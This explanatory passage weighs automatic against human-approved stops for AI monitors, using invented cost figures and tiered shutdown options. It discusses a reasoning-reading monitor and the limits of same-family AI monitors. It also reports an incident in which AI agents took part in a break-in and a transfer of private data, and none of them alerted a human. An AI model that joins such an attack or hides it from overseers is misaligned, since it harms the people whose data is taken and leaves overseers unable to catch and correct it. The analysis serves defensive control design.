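An automatic stop doesn't wait for anyone to wake up, but it also acts on every false alarm. OpenAI's two reports on the incident give no false-alarm rate, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a company does 10,000 test runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000. That makes 365 false alarms a year. Suppose also that once in twenty years, a half-hour delay would let a dangerous model escape and do $100 billion of harm. The delay then costs an average of $5 billion a year.

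If pausing a test costs $5,000 and there is one false alarm a day, automatic pauses for false alarms would cost about $1.8 million a year, so the company should not wait for a person to decide. For a public service, where a false stop might cost $200 million, the same rate would cost $73 billion a year. Automatic stops would then be worthwhile only if false alarms fell below 25 a year, or about one every two weeks.

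A company can first automate the less disruptive steps, such as pausing one run, cancelling its credentials or closing an outgoing connection. Before fully shutting down a public service, it can give a person a short time to decide, with the shutdown going ahead if they don't respond. More drastic steps, such as cutting the power to a whole building, can stay manual unless the model is dangerous enough to justify frequent outages.

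OpenAI expects its improved monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, to give much earlier warnings. It estimates that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour after studying that incident. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack.

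When the monitor is itself an AI model, it may share weaknesses with the model it watches. In July, some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but Casar points out that none of them alerted a human. The company should therefore not rely solely on a monitor from the same model family. A simple meter cannot judge a model's intentions, but it closes the connection after a fixed amount of data regardless of any message from another agent.
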